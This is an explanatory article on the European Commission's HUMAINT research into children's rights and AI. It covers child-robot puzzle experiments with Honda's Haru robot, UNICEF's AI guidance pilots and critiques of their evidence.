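# HUMAINT research on children's rights, child-robot interaction and AI

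## The project, the researchers and the rights at stake

HUMAINT, short for "Human behaviour and Machine Intelligence", is a European Commission research project on how artificial intelligence affects the way people think, decide and develop. Part of its work concerns children. Vicky Charisi, who had joined the project by mid-2018, and her colleagues ran experiments in which children solved puzzles alongside a small tabletop robot called Haru. She and her collaborators also used Haru to try out UNICEF guidance on AI, and in 2022 she was first author of a report on AI and the rights of the child.

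### HUMAINT and the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. Its researchers supply evidence to the officials who draft EU policy, but they do not speak for the Commission, and JRC reports carry a notice to that effect. JRC recommendations about children and AI are therefore advice from scientists and do not bind governments or companies.

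HUMAINT began in late 2017 at the JRC's site in Seville. The JRC planned it as a three-year project within its Centre for Advanced Studies, a unit for emerging questions between science and policy, according to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*. Its leader, Emilia Gómez, also belonged to the university's music technology group. Specialists in cognitive science, machine learning, human-computer interaction and economics met in Barcelona for a kick-off workshop on 5 and 6 March 2018. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC* describes their task as drawing up a roadmap covering human and machine intelligence, how algorithms might affect people's cognitive abilities and decisions, and the need for evaluation and regulation.

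The project started from the idea that AI can help people interpret data but can also change how they reach decisions, sometimes without their noticing. To study this, the team combined behavioural experiments with machine learning and statistics, a mix that the JRC's summary, *HUMAINT*, presents as one of the project's main characteristics. The project also covered social and emotional development, which brought children into the research.

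The project has continued beyond its initial three years. Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, a Commission page updated in March 2026, describes an established JRC team that aims to support the EU's push for AI adoption while putting citizens' safety and fundamental rights first. The team develops methods for trustworthy AI and contributes scientific advice to EU policy. Its listed examples are recommender systems, facial processing, conversational systems and automated driving, but not robots. The impact of algorithms on children remains a stated concern.

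Seven authors from three JRC units wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (Charisi, Chaudron and colleagues, 2022), although the report is usually associated with HUMAINT. The units dealt with the digital economy, cybersecurity and digital citizens, and human capital and employment. According to the report, it was part of a JRC research activity of the same name (AIRoC), which the JRC ran under a project on cybersecurity education, awareness and societal aspects and linked to HUMAINT. HUMAINT contributed its research on behaviour and development.

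### The researchers and their field

Charisi works in child-robot interaction, a young field that studies how children behave with robots, learn from them and think about them. *The Near Future of Children's Robotics* (Charisi, Alcorn and colleagues, 2018) described researchers in design, engineering, developmental psychology and educational technology who worked on similar problems with little contact and had no dedicated conference or journal for comparing results. Hackers had already exposed security holes in internet-connected toys, and the paper warned that the public might swing from trusting robots too much to rejecting them outright.

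Four years later, the evidence was still limited. In the 2022 report, Charisi and colleagues pointed to a shortage of large studies and of studies lasting more than several months. Most experiments used tasks with a fixed end in controlled settings, and the great majority took place in developed countries. A child who has never met a robot may watch it closely, or try harder in front of it, simply because it is new, and researchers cannot tell from a week-long study whether the effect would have worn off.

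Charisi earned her doctorate in human-computer interaction and creativity at University College London's Institute of Education. She then worked on robots for autistic and typically developing children as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. She spent six years at the JRC, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Vicky Charisi*, and ran field studies and design workshops with children in Europe, the United States, Asia and Africa. She has since left the Commission. The Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology's *Vasiliki Charisi* lists her as a research scientist at the alliance, working on human-AI interaction and robots, and as a research fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

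Three of Charisi's co-authors appear repeatedly: Emilia Gómez, Marina Escobar-Planas and Randy Gomez. Emilia Gómez and Escobar-Planas both contributed to the robot experiments and the 2022 report. Escobar-Planas is named on a 2021 experiment with Haru that Charisi summarised for a Greek audience in *Artificial Intelligence and Children's Cognitive Development* (2022). Randy Gomez is a senior scientist at Honda Research Institute Japan, the company laboratory that develops Haru. In a 2020 article by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), he describes the design aim as "a personal robot that people really felt a connection with".

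His part in the research calls for some caution, because the experiments on Haru are not independent of Honda. A company that wants people to feel a connection with its robot has an interest in how researchers judge that connection. Robotics researchers often work with the maker of their machine, since nobody else can easily adapt it, and the collaboration gave the JRC a robot it could control in detail.

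### Social robots, and Haru in particular

Robots for children are broadly of two kinds. Children program the first kind, a wheeled or jointed machine that carries out their instructions and turns abstract code into visible movement. The second kind, the social robot, interacts with the child. In the 2022 report, Charisi and colleagues define it as an AI-enabled system with a body, sensors and motors that can perceive and process people's social signals and respond in a socially meaningful way. The two kinds can overlap, but the JRC experiments use social robots.

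A robot's body matters because children readily attribute agency to things that move towards a goal or respond to what happens around them, treating them as if they had purposes of their own. Psychologists have studied this tendency since Jean Piaget in the 1920s, and it varies with age, culture and the cues a designer builds in. Earlier research that Charisi and colleagues cited in 2018 found that children tended to credit robots with agency and social competence even when they knew the robots were artificial.

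That finding suggests that explaining to children that a robot is not alive may not be enough to prevent misplaced trust. If they still trust it after the explanation, its look and behaviour are part of the cause. A friendly design can then lead a child to overtrust the robot, which means relying on it or confiding in it more than its abilities and safeguards warrant. Because it has a body, a connected robot in a bedroom may also combine sight, sound and movement into a fuller record of a child's surroundings than an app would usually obtain.

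Haru's designers wanted people to see something humanlike in the robot without expecting too much of it, so they avoided a literal human or animal shape. *Art, Design and Communication Theory in Creating the Communicative Social Robot 'Haru'* (Sandry, Gomez and Nakamura, 2021) describes how animators first sketched the robot as a character. Volunteers then acted out emotions twice, once as themselves and once as they imagined Haru would. Haru has a face but no hands, and its eyes and neck express much of what a person would convey with their arms and shoulders.

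*Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction* (Charisi, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) describes the version of the robot that the JRC used. It had five degrees of freedom: the base turned, the neck leaned, and the eyes could tilt, roll and slide in and out. Each eye was a small LCD screen that could play video. Lights formed the mouth and eyebrows, and the robot had speakers and microphones. It had no camera of its own for perceiving the scene, so the researchers placed a Kinect, a motion-sensing camera made for video games, elsewhere in the room. They could combine movements, eye animations and sounds into short routines and trigger each one when needed.

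In the 2020 experiment, Haru had the physical form required by the definition of a social robot but did not yet choose its own responses. A hidden operator watched the child through the camera and chose them, and Haru communicated through movement, light and wordless sounds. The study could therefore show how children respond to a certain pattern of robot behaviour, but not whether an AI system would interpret a child's behaviour well enough to produce that pattern unaided.

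Later versions of Haru have come closer to autonomy. The Haru in *Developing Autonomous Robot-Mediated Behavior Coaching Sessions with Haru* (2024) has seven degrees of freedom, a synthetic voice and speech recognition. Honda (2024) describes a robot 30 centimetres tall with a built-in camera, and announces ten units for the children's cancer ward of a hospital in Seville. By August 2026, *How Should I Pick a Foundation Model for My Robot?* (2026) was using Haru as its example of a robot that needs a suitable language model, here to lead English conversation practice among Japanese high-school students. Children's responses to a robot that beeps and points with its lights are weak evidence of how they would respond to one that talks.

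### The Convention and the digital environment

The legal background is the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989 and which came into force in 1990. It has 196 parties, including every EU member state. The United States is the only eligible country that has not ratified it. The treaty has 54 articles and covers people under 18, except where national law sets an earlier age of majority. It binds states, so it affects robot makers mainly through the laws those states pass.

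Lawyers and policymakers commonly sort children's rights into three groups. Protection covers freedom from harm, such as violence, exploitation and unlawful intrusion into private life. Provision covers what children should receive, including schooling and health care. Participation covers their say in matters that affect them and their freedom to express themselves, find information and meet others. UNICEF's guidance on AI summarizes the three as doing no harm, doing good and including all children. A classroom robot can affect all three at once, since it may record a pupil's voice, help with a lesson and reflect design choices that nobody asked the pupil about.

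The treaty predates the web, and its text needed interpretation before anyone could apply it to such a robot. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, interpreted it for the digital environment in *General comment No. 25* (2021), which mentions both AI and robotics. A general comment is guidance on how states should carry out duties they have already accepted under the treaty. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries while preparing this one.

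The document applies four principles throughout. States should prevent discrimination, treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, safeguard life, survival and development, and give due weight to children's views. The committee adds that measures should follow a child's evolving capacities, so the right balance will differ between a six-year-old and a teenager. It also asks states to require businesses to assess how their products affect children's rights and to publish the results.

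Some passages are directly relevant to social robots. The committee wants strong data protection for connected toys and warns that digital devices should not replace in-person contact among children or between children and their carers. It also says states should ensure that automated systems "are not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Read literally, this would rule out much of what social robots are designed to do. Honda, for example, describes the hospital version of Haru as analysing facial expressions and tone of voice in order to give emotionally supportive responses. A narrower reading is more plausible because the surrounding text is about manipulation and interference with freedom of thought, but the committee does not explain how to distinguish encouragement from manipulation.

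The 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of General comment No. 25* credits the general comment with influencing developments from the African Union to Brazil and Indonesia. The foundation, a children's digital rights charity, chaired the steering committee that developed the document, so it is not an independent judge of the document's success.

Neither the treaty nor the general comment ranks rights for cases in which they conflict. For example, a messaging service that bars everyone under a certain age protects children's privacy, because a child with no account leaves no messages or contacts for the company to collect. But the ban also limits participation, because it removes a place where the child could talk with friends, look for information or join a campaign. Enforcing it may even reduce privacy if the company has to collect proof of age.

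The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child offers tests for such a case. Privacy measures should not "arbitrarily limit" other rights, and restrictions on children's expression should be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Committee gives a definite answer for online counselling and preventive services, which should not have to obtain a parent's consent before a child uses them. A consent rule would ordinarily count as protection, but it could stop a child from getting help when the parent is the danger.

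## Experiments on children solving problems with a robot

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the JRC experiments, children and Haru worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. The disks start in a pile on one peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the pile on another peg, moving only one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

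The minimum number of moves needed to solve a puzzle with d disks is 2^d − 1. The largest disk cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg. Moving those d − 1 disks there takes as many moves as solving a puzzle of that size, moving the largest disk takes one move, and moving the others back on top of it takes the same number as before. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum and adds one. Three disks need 7 moves, four need 15 and seven need 127.

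Psychologists use the puzzle to measure planning and inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting response. With two disks, for example, the small one has to go to the spare peg first, even though putting it on the target peg looks like progress. The measure is imperfect because, as Charisi and colleagues noted in 2020, players can also manage with a simpler strategy, choosing whatever move makes the pegs look more like the finished pile.

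### Help at every turn or on request

The 2020 experiment tested whether children solve problems better if they choose when to involve the robot, Haru. Twenty children aged 6 to 11 took part at a summer camp in a Spanish primary school. Each had four sessions of 10 to 15 minutes within a week, the first and last alone and the middle two with Haru. Ten children took turns with the robot. After each of their moves, Haru signalled whether the move was good and then suggested the best next move, using lights to indicate a disk and a peg. The other ten worked by themselves and could ask Haru for a suggestion by speaking or pressing a button.

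Robotics researchers call the use of a hidden operator, as in this experiment, the Wizard of Oz technique. It lets them test a form of interaction before the software for it exists. The technique often involves deception, because participants believe the machine is acting by itself. But Charisi and colleagues told the children beforehand how people programmed and operated Haru, and hid the operator only to avoid distracting them.

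The researchers scored each puzzle by the share of wasted moves:

K = (moves made − fewest possible moves) / fewest possible moves

Lower scores are better, and a perfect solution scores 0. A child who takes 30 moves to solve the puzzle with four disks, when the minimum is 15, scores 1.

While Haru was suggesting every other move, the turn-taking group stayed close to the best route, with an average K of 0.12 on the six-disk puzzle. The on-request group strayed further from it, averaging 1.18. In the last session, without the robot, the on-request group did better overall. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). If the two kinds of help had the same effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time.

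| Disks | Fewest moves | Average K, turn-taking group (puzzles) | Average K, on-request group (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | none attempted | 0.60 (1) |
| 5 | 31 | 3.52 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
| 6 | 63 | 1.78 (4) | 2.55 (2) |
| 7 | 127 | 1.59 (5) | 1.15 (4) |

These last-session scores come from only 20 puzzles. The widest gap, at five disks, is based on two puzzles per group. At six disks, the turn-taking group did better. The confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 0.020 to 1.237, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

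Six of the ten children in the on-request group missed the first session, and one did not finish the last, so improvement can be measured for at most four of the ten. Nobody can check whether the two groups started with equal skill, and in groups this small, a few strong puzzle-solvers could account for the whole difference between them. For both groups combined, the change between the first and last sessions was not significant (p = 0.286).

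Even if the gap is real, its cause is uncertain. Children in the on-request group chose more of their own moves during the robot sessions, so they also had more practice. The experiment had no third group that practised without a robot, which would have helped to separate the effect of practice from the effect of choosing when to get help.

Charisi and colleagues defend the small sample by citing the microgenetic method, in which researchers closely observe a few people while an ability is changing to see how the change happens. They also cite earlier long-term robot studies with 19 and 14 children. This defence is sound for their detailed case studies. One eight-year-old in the turn-taking group, whom they call Sophie, was working alone with four disks when she went wrong at a point that required a detour through the spare peg. With Haru, she solved both the four-disk and five-disk puzzles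 perfectly. Alone again with five disks, she showed the necessary restraint at four of the eight points that required it. She had improved, but her perfect scores had depended on the robot's suggestions.

A statistical comparison between the groups needs enough children to average out differences in ability, and the microgenetic method does not remove that need. According to the paper, microgenetic studies usually compare conditions descriptively.

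Nine of the ten children who could ask the robot for help did so, mostly at points where it was easy to leave the best route. Younger children on smaller puzzles asked more often. But six children who asked rarely or not at all wasted many moves, with K between 1.11 and 1.66, while three who asked often scored 0.25 or better. A robot that only waits for requests may therefore leave some struggling children without help. Charisi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the robot lets children explore but steps in at the hard points.

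### A robot that gives bad advice

The next experiment paired children with each other in sessions with the robot and varied the quality of its advice. *The Effects of Robot Cognitive Reliability and Social Positioning* (Charisi, Merino and colleagues, 2021) reports on 84 children aged 5 to 8. Escobar Planas's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children* (2024), gives a fuller account, based on the 81 children whose data was not lost to technical problems.

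Haru now spoke, and software tracked the children and the disks and selected Haru's behaviour, although an experimenter used a joystick to keep track of turns and requests for help. The robot always suggested the best move in its reliable version and a poor one in its unreliable version, but the children decided what to do. The researchers also varied the robot's social positioning, which the thesis describes as expressivity. One version used warm phrases and changed its pitch and speed, while the other kept a flat, serious voice. Each pair of children encountered one of the four combinations of reliability and expressivity. They first played without help, then took turns with Haru, and finally played with Haru helping only on request.

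Children performed much worse while Haru was giving them bad advice. Escobar Planas reports an average K of 0.41 for pairs with the reliable robot and 2.23 for pairs with the unreliable one. On a four-disk puzzle, that would mean about 21 moves compared with 48. In the final phase, she found no significant difference in performance between the conditions, so there is no evidence that good advice taught the children more than bad advice did.

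Escobar Planas concludes that the children learned over the session whichever robot they met, but her figures do not establish this. Average K rose from 0.31 in the first phase to 1.52 in the last, and a higher K means more wasted moves. Harder puzzles may explain the rise, but then the comparison cannot measure learning. The 2020 paper has the same problem because it treats a higher median K in the last session as a sign of learning. Rerunning the analysis on the original data could help. Spitale, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction*, call such checks paramount for scientific validity, but outsiders must request the 2020 data from the paper's lead author.

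The best-known result of the 2021 experiment, reported in the abstract of *The Effects of Robot Cognitive Reliability and Social Positioning*, is that children performed better with the reliable robot but interacted more with each other about the task with the unreliable one. This is plausible because children have more to discuss when an answer is doubtful than when it is perfect. A robot meant to help children finish the puzzle should therefore give the best advice it can, but constant correct advice may get in the way if the aim is for them to learn to work together.

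The thesis weakens the second half of this trade-off. Escobar Planas counted task-related speech and pointing per move, and found no significant difference between the four conditions while Haru was giving advice. But with the unreliable, flat-voiced robot, one child tended to do more of the planning than the other, and pairs that shared the planning unevenly also performed worse. The two accounts may be compatible, since pairs with bad advice made more moves and could have talked more in total without talking more per move. However, more talk may not be a benefit if it comes mainly from one child.

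The 2021 paper proposes a robot that adapts by combining the behaviours tested. Deliberately giving children wrong answers would be a poor way to do this. Pairs who had met the unreliable robot asked for help sooner in the final phase, after an average of 48 seconds compared with 98 for the other pairs, so bad advice had not taught them to work without the robot. Holding back a hint or asking the quieter child for an idea could also leave room for discussion without misleading anyone, but the experiment did not test either option.

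### What the children thought of Haru

After the game, the researchers interviewed each child separately. *That Robot Played with Us!* (Escobar-Planas, Charisi and Gómez, 2022) analyses these interviews, and the later thesis gives the detailed figures. Nearly all the children said the robot could be their friend (94%) and thought it would like to be (98%). Only 9% thought it could harm anybody. This low figure suggests that the children were not simply saying yes to everything, although young children may agree too readily with an adult's questions.

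Most children could tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked whether Haru never made mistakes or sometimes did, 82% of the answers matched the version of the robot the child had met. Children who thought Haru made mistakes were more likely to say that they had helped it (94%, compared with 61% of those who thought it made none). One child said that a player could ignore Haru's advice when it was wrong.

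Bad advice had no detectable effect on whether children thought the robot could help with their homework, but the robot's tone of voice did have an effect. Everyone counted in the expressive group said that it could help, against 79% in the neutral group. One child who had met the unreliable robot was not worried about errors: "if it gives me the wrong answer, I erase it". This works only if the child can recognise a wrong answer, and homework often covers things a child does not yet know. The friendly manner made the robot seem more capable without improving its advice, which is one way that overtrust could begin.

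The thesis tested nine possible influences on each of four questions, and 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives on average, so these results should be read with some caution. The links between warmth and homework, and between noticing mistakes and feeling helpful, are among the strongest (both p = 0.001). The finding that children with the reliable robot were more likely to say it had helped them is weaker (p = 0.038) and could easily be due to chance.

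### Other experiments on robot errors and trust

A robot's errors do not always change children's behaviour. In a 2023 experiment with 72 children aged 7 to 10, the humanoid robot NAO made a mistake during a computational-thinking task. The researchers found no measurable effect on how much the children liked or trusted it, whether they followed its recommendations, or how well they did. The unreliable Haru gave poor advice at every turn, so the difference may partly reflect how often each robot failed and how serious the consequences were. The NAO researchers also noted limitations in how they had staged the error.

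*Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) examined how children respond when a robot repeatedly fails. Fifty-nine children aged 8 to 10 asked a small robot named Simon to call the researcher back into the room. A hidden operator made it answer three times that it did not understand. The children reworded the request, became frustrated and in some cases added "please". Many also looked for the researcher or called out, which adults in an earlier version of the experiment had not done. Unlike the children in the 2020 Haru study, these children learned about the operator only afterwards.

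The children's ratings of Simon's competence, likeability and trustworthiness did not change significantly. Parreira and colleagues interpret this as resilience and advise designers to let minor errors pass without elaborate apologies. They relate the result to work by Stower and colleagues, in which children judged a robot's reliability separately from how they saw it as a social partner. The finding is less reassuring for child protection, because a child who still trusts a robot after repeated failures may keep relying on one that is untrustworthy. However, the failures lasted only 36 seconds on average, and five rating questions may miss small changes.

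Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Help Me?*, found that children trusted a robot more when it asked them for help. Children also felt closer to the robot when it made an emotional request than when it simply stated its emotion. The children who noticed Haru's mistakes had seen themselves as helpers without being asked. Flanagan and colleagues' result shows that a designer can produce some of this attachment on purpose, which is relevant to the UN committee's concern about systems that influence children's emotions.

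Some recent work uses activities other than puzzles. In *Yeah, I Can Play That*, Eggers and Sievers (2026) took the humanoid robot Pepper to a German daycare centre to make music with children aged 3 to 6. They made only two visits and did no systematic analysis, so the work offers design ideas rather than evidence of an effect. They also repeat the 2021 finding that an unreliable robot led to more task-related interaction, but omit the qualification given in the thesis.

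### Children's rights in robot research

Measures such as wasted moves and friendship ratings cover only part of what matters to a child who uses a robot. In *Children's Fundamental Rights in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, DiPaola, Charisi and colleagues (2023) examined how far the field had addressed children's rights. They found 37 papers that addressed at least one of the rights in UNICEF's AI guidance. The papers concentrated on inclusion, and some other rights received little attention.

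DiPaola and colleagues also found that roboticists and UNICEF use different terms. This makes the gaps harder to measure, because a robotics paper may deal with a right without using the words a policy reader would search for. The 2020 Haru experiment overlaps with children's rights because letting a child decide when the robot should help is a question of participation as well as teaching method. The researchers, though, tested it mainly for its effect on puzzle-solving.

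In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*, Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot might help assess the wellbeing of children aged 8 to 11 who have a language disorder or a background of forced migration. For this first stage, they consulted parents and professionals, not the children, although the child's own agency was emphasized in the discussions. Their recommendations include human oversight and safeguards on content.

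## Testing UNICEF's guidance on the Haru robot

### Nine requirements and a call for pilots

UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, began working on AI with the Finnish government in 2019. Many governments were publishing AI strategies, and UNICEF reviewed 19 of them to see what was planned for children. It found little about how AI would affect children, according to its *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020). The references to children were mostly about training them as future workers. UNICEF wrote the guidance to fill this gap and addressed it to governments and companies.

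More than 200 experts and officials from 39 countries took part in workshops on what the guidance should cover. UNICEF also ran workshops with 245 adolescents in five countries (Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States), which UNICEF's *Adolescent Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Report* describes. The first draft came out in September 2020. It set nine requirements for AI, and version 2 kept them in November 2021:

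1. support for children's development and well-being
2. inclusion of children, among both the users and the makers of AI
3. fairness and non-discrimination
4. protection of data and privacy
5. safety
6. transparency, explainability and accountability
7. knowledge of AI and children's rights among governments and businesses
8. preparation of children for AI now and in the future
9. an environment in which everyone can contribute to child-centred AI

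A company that accepts all nine requirements still has to work out what explainability, for example, means for a seven-year-old. UNICEF therefore invited governments and companies to apply the draft and report openly on what worked and what did not. It found some partners through its own network, among organisations already interested in the subject. UNICEF's *Pilot testing 'Policy Guidance on AI for Children'* summarises the eight resulting case studies. The partners included a Helsinki hospital with a mental health chatbot, the fashion retailer H&M and a US county that uses an algorithm to identify families who may need support with a newborn. Honda Research Institute Japan and the JRC tested the guidance on Haru, the only robot among the eight cases.

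Honda and the JRC concentrated on fairness and explainability but also worked on privacy and safety. No pilot covered all nine requirements. Steven Vosloo, the UNICEF specialist behind the guidance, said at a 2023 session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, that picking two or three is fine because some requirements matter more to a given project (IGF transcript, *AI & Child Rights*, 2023). That is reasonable for a trial, but it also lets a company skip the requirements that would be hardest for its product to meet.

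### What fairness meant in Tokyo and eastern Uganda

Honda and the JRC had found little research on what fairness means between a child and a robot, so they asked children. Twenty pupils at a Tokyo high school and 24 at a primary school in eastern Uganda took part in four sessions run with their teachers. UNICEF's case study on Haru, *Honda Research Institute Japan & European Commission, Joint Research Centre*, describes the sessions. The first introduced children's rights and assistive robots. In the second, pupils talked about fair and unfair treatment in their own lives. The third used an invented story, a traditional local one and *Pinocchio*, which gave both groups some material in common. The pupils discussed fairness in robots only in the last session, when they imagined one as a gate guard, a learning companion, a teacher and a friend.

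This order makes sense because most children have views about unfair people, but a child who has never used a robot will struggle to say what a fair one would do.

The Ugandan children stressed physical safety and scarcity. One example of unfairness was having to sleep outside because a house was overcrowded. The children in Japan talked more about psychological harm and emotional manipulation, such as adults telling a child off without understanding why the child misbehaved. A designer could use both answers, because a robot that divides turns equally addresses a worry about sharing but could still reprimand a child who had misunderstood the rules.

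A sample of 44 pupils may be large enough for drawing up a list of things to design for, since one child's concern is enough to add an item. It cannot show how Ugandan and Japanese children differ in general, because with only one school per country, differences between the schools cannot be separated from differences between the countries. Pupils also did some activities in groups or as a whole class, so one child's vivid story could have influenced many answers.

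Charisi acknowledged at the IGF session that the Ugandan and Japanese groups differed economically as well as culturally. Joy Nakhayenze, a teacher at the Ugandan school, described a rural school with power and internet problems, where staff might have only one phone or laptop to work with. She said all the students in the Japanese school had computers. The pupils' ages may also have differed, but this is unclear because UNICEF calls the Ugandan school a primary school, while Nakhayenze said her students were 13 to 18.

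UNICEF nevertheless draws the lesson from the pilot that cultural and economic status significantly influences what children need from robots. That may well be true, but researchers would need to study richer and poorer schools in each country to separate the effects of culture and economic status. *Children across societies punish unfairness* gives an idea of the scale that cross-cultural claims require. It describes an experiment in which more than 500 children aged 5 to 15, in six countries including Uganda, could punish another child for being unfair.

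UNICEF's caption for the fairness requirement, "AI must be for all children", is also a problem. *Toy story or children story?*, a legal critique of AI and robots for children, objects that non-discrimination is not necessarily about giving every child AI. The Ugandan pupils, for example, discussed imaginary robots because the project had no robot at their school. Sending one would have widened access to Haru but not shown whether Haru treats children fairly. A school without reliable electricity may also have better uses for the money.

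### From children's wishes to parts of the robot

In early design sessions, children said they wanted to tell Haru personal stories, provided it did not pass them on. The team responded by adding a privacy module to the software, with several levels of protection. UNICEF says the module is meant to give children, their parents and their carers control over private information. This is not quite what the children asked for, since a child may want to keep a story from a parent. The case study does not explain who decides when the two disagree, a problem that designers of any robot for the family home will have to address.

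The children also wanted to understand Haru's behaviour and intentions, so the team added a second module that gives explanations in phrases written for children. Haru tells the child which sensors and cameras it is using and offers to turn the camera off. If the child accepts, the activity continues but Haru stops tracking the child's movements. An advantage over a form that a parent signs in advance is that the child can refuse during the activity and keep playing. Honda also designed the perception software to respond to people without identifying them, and not to use their data to improve the AI.

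A single switch may still be too crude for a home. *Our business, not the robot's* describes a later study in which researchers gave families booklets of imagined scenes with Haru, set anywhere from the kitchen to a child's bedroom, and asked how comfortable they would be. The study draws on the theory that people judge the sharing of information by its setting, including who receives it. A child who is happy for Haru to watch a puzzle at the kitchen table might not want it watching at bedtime.

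Haru also explained its advice on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The software chose the kind of explanation based on the child's earlier performance and a teaching goal, and Haru then gave the child a hint and explained how the algorithm worked. The team tried this with pupils in Tokyo. UNICEF reports that the pupils got better at the puzzle and understood Haru better, but it gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, so they could have improved at the puzzle through practice alone.

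Haru's explanations covered its sensors and its hints. *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction*, a 2026 review, recommends that a robot that reads emotions should ideally also tell the child what emotion it has inferred and what information it used, at a level the child can follow. Honda wants Haru to process emotional cues, so a child who knows only that the camera is on would be missing important information.

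The fairness sessions produced no comparable module, but the team concluded from them that storytelling is a good way to learn what children think. Honda began building a library of stories for Haru and an online platform where children could share their own. The team had also set out to find measurable elements of fairness in a robot, but the case study lists none.

Being open with children about the fact that a robot is a machine can reduce their trust in it and their sense of friendship with it, according to *Future friends?*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research results service. The finding comes from CHILDROBOT, a University of Amsterdam project funded by the European Research Council, which studied more than 1,600 children aged eight and nine. In its experiments, each child interacted with a preprogrammed robot at a school or museum and then answered an interviewer's questions.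 Jochen Peter, who presented the results, suggests that a robot should itself tell children that it is a machine.

Lower trust can be good. Nearly all the children in the 2021 Haru experiment thought the robot could be their friend, and a child who trusted it slightly less might hesitate to tell it a secret. But a weaker bond would conflict with Honda's aims for the robot. It is not known whether Haru's explanations weaken that bond. Telling a child "I am a machine" is different from pointing out a camera, and some children may trust a robot more because it tells them what it can see. Honda and the JRC could find out by measuring trust with and without the explanations.

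### Robots in particular

UNICEF wrote the guidance for AI in general, but robots raise some problems of their own. While working on Haru, the researchers began to develop a separate framework. *Social Robots and Children's Fundamental Rights* (Charisi, Gasser and colleagues, 2021) aims to identify the main risks and opportunities, who should act on them and what steps they could take. The framework has four components: connectivity, autonomy, embodiment and social embeddedness.

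Connectivity is a robot's link to networks and other devices, which might let an outsider access its camera. Autonomy is how much the robot acts without human direction. A highly autonomous robot could give a child harmful advice before any adult noticed. Embodiment means having a physical body, which UNICEF warns may lead to overtrust, deception and manipulation. Social embeddedness concerns the robot's place in a child's relationships. Charisi and colleagues point out that children can perceive robots as part of their social groups, so a robot may affect how they develop.

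Designers can adjust these components separately. For long, unsupervised trials in homes, Honda replaced the physical Haru with a tablet version that had the same AI functions. This removed the risk from moving parts, but children could still confide in the tablet.

In June 2021 a team in England put a 1.2-metre-tall Pepper robot in the corridor of a special school for 13 days and kept it offline. About 50 pupils aged 13 to 16 could use it whenever they liked. *UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children* (Lemaignan, Newbutt and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team applied all nine of the guidance's requirements to the project, whereas the Haru pilot centred on two. Charisi was a co-author, so this was not a fully independent test of the guidance.

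The autistic pupils and their teachers wanted the robot, Pepper, to support well-being, whereas earlier projects had often used robots to teach autistic children social skills. Pepper therefore offered eight activities, including stories, jokes, calm music and cuddles. Pupils who did not speak answered it by pressing large buttons with icons. Pepper stored no video or audio. The researchers also wrote down more than 60 questions that pupils asked about the robot, to learn what an explanation would need to cover.

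Some requirements were easy to meet. The evidence for informing governments and businesses includes a university press release and TikTok posts, and almost any project could meet this requirement if such publicity is enough.

Placing Pepper in a shared corridor meant that every pupil could approach it, which Lemaignan and colleagues present as a matter of fairness. It also made the robot difficult to avoid, so consent to use it was of limited value to a child who didn't want it there at all. One pupil, who was afraid of technology that did not work properly, entered the school by another door so as not to see it. Another, in the classroom next to Pepper, kept asking when "that stupid robot" would leave. The researchers offered to interrupt the study, but the school wanted it to continue, and the second pupil's teacher reported that the boy was spending more time in class than before.

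One girl became attached to Pepper, listening to its stories, stroking its head and holding its hands. The team had planned for the robot's departure by having it say goodbye at a school assembly. The day after the study ended, her father wrote that she was sad Pepper had gone and hoped to meet it again. He said seeing Pepper had become "the highlight of her days". The paper reports such cases but leaves the analysis of Pepper's effects on well-being for later. It therefore shows that a team can work with the guidance in a difficult setting, but doesn't establish that the pupils were better off.

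### Working with the company that makes the robot

The Haru pilot has a similar limit, and it calls for more caution because Honda helped to run it. Eleonore Pauwels wrote the case study for UNICEF, with support from Randy Gomez of Honda and Charisi of the JRC. UNICEF labels it a working document, accepts no responsibility for errors and notes that the text may not reflect UNICEF's views. Some claims are hard to assess. For instance, the case study reports that attendance at the Ugandan school rose during the project, especially among girls, but gives no numbers.

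It is also hard to tell how much the guidance changed Haru. Pauwels writes in one passage that the team conceived the robot from scratch with children's rights in mind, and in another that Honda revisited its original design. Charisi told the IGF session that the JRC and Honda were working together on Haru before they applied to join the pilot. Engineers who were consulting children anyway might have added a camera switch without UNICEF's help.

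Independent ethical reviews could strengthen the scrutiny of such pilots. In another pilot, the US county with the newborn programme commissioned and published two of these reviews and responded to each of their recommendations, according to *How to design AI for children* (Pauwels, 2021). The case study on Haru mentions no such review.

Still, the partners have a serious argument for working with industry, because a principle protects a child only once a developer builds it into a product. Gomez told the IGF session that Honda had devoted a significant share of its research resources to technology for children in response to UNICEF's call. Bernhard Sendhoff, who heads Honda's research institutes, argued that protecting children and supporting them go together, and that developers should listen more to the young people who are often the first to use new technology. A 16-year-old from a Tokyo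 high school described designing some of Haru's behaviour, talking to its engineers and waiting while they dealt with an overheated robot.

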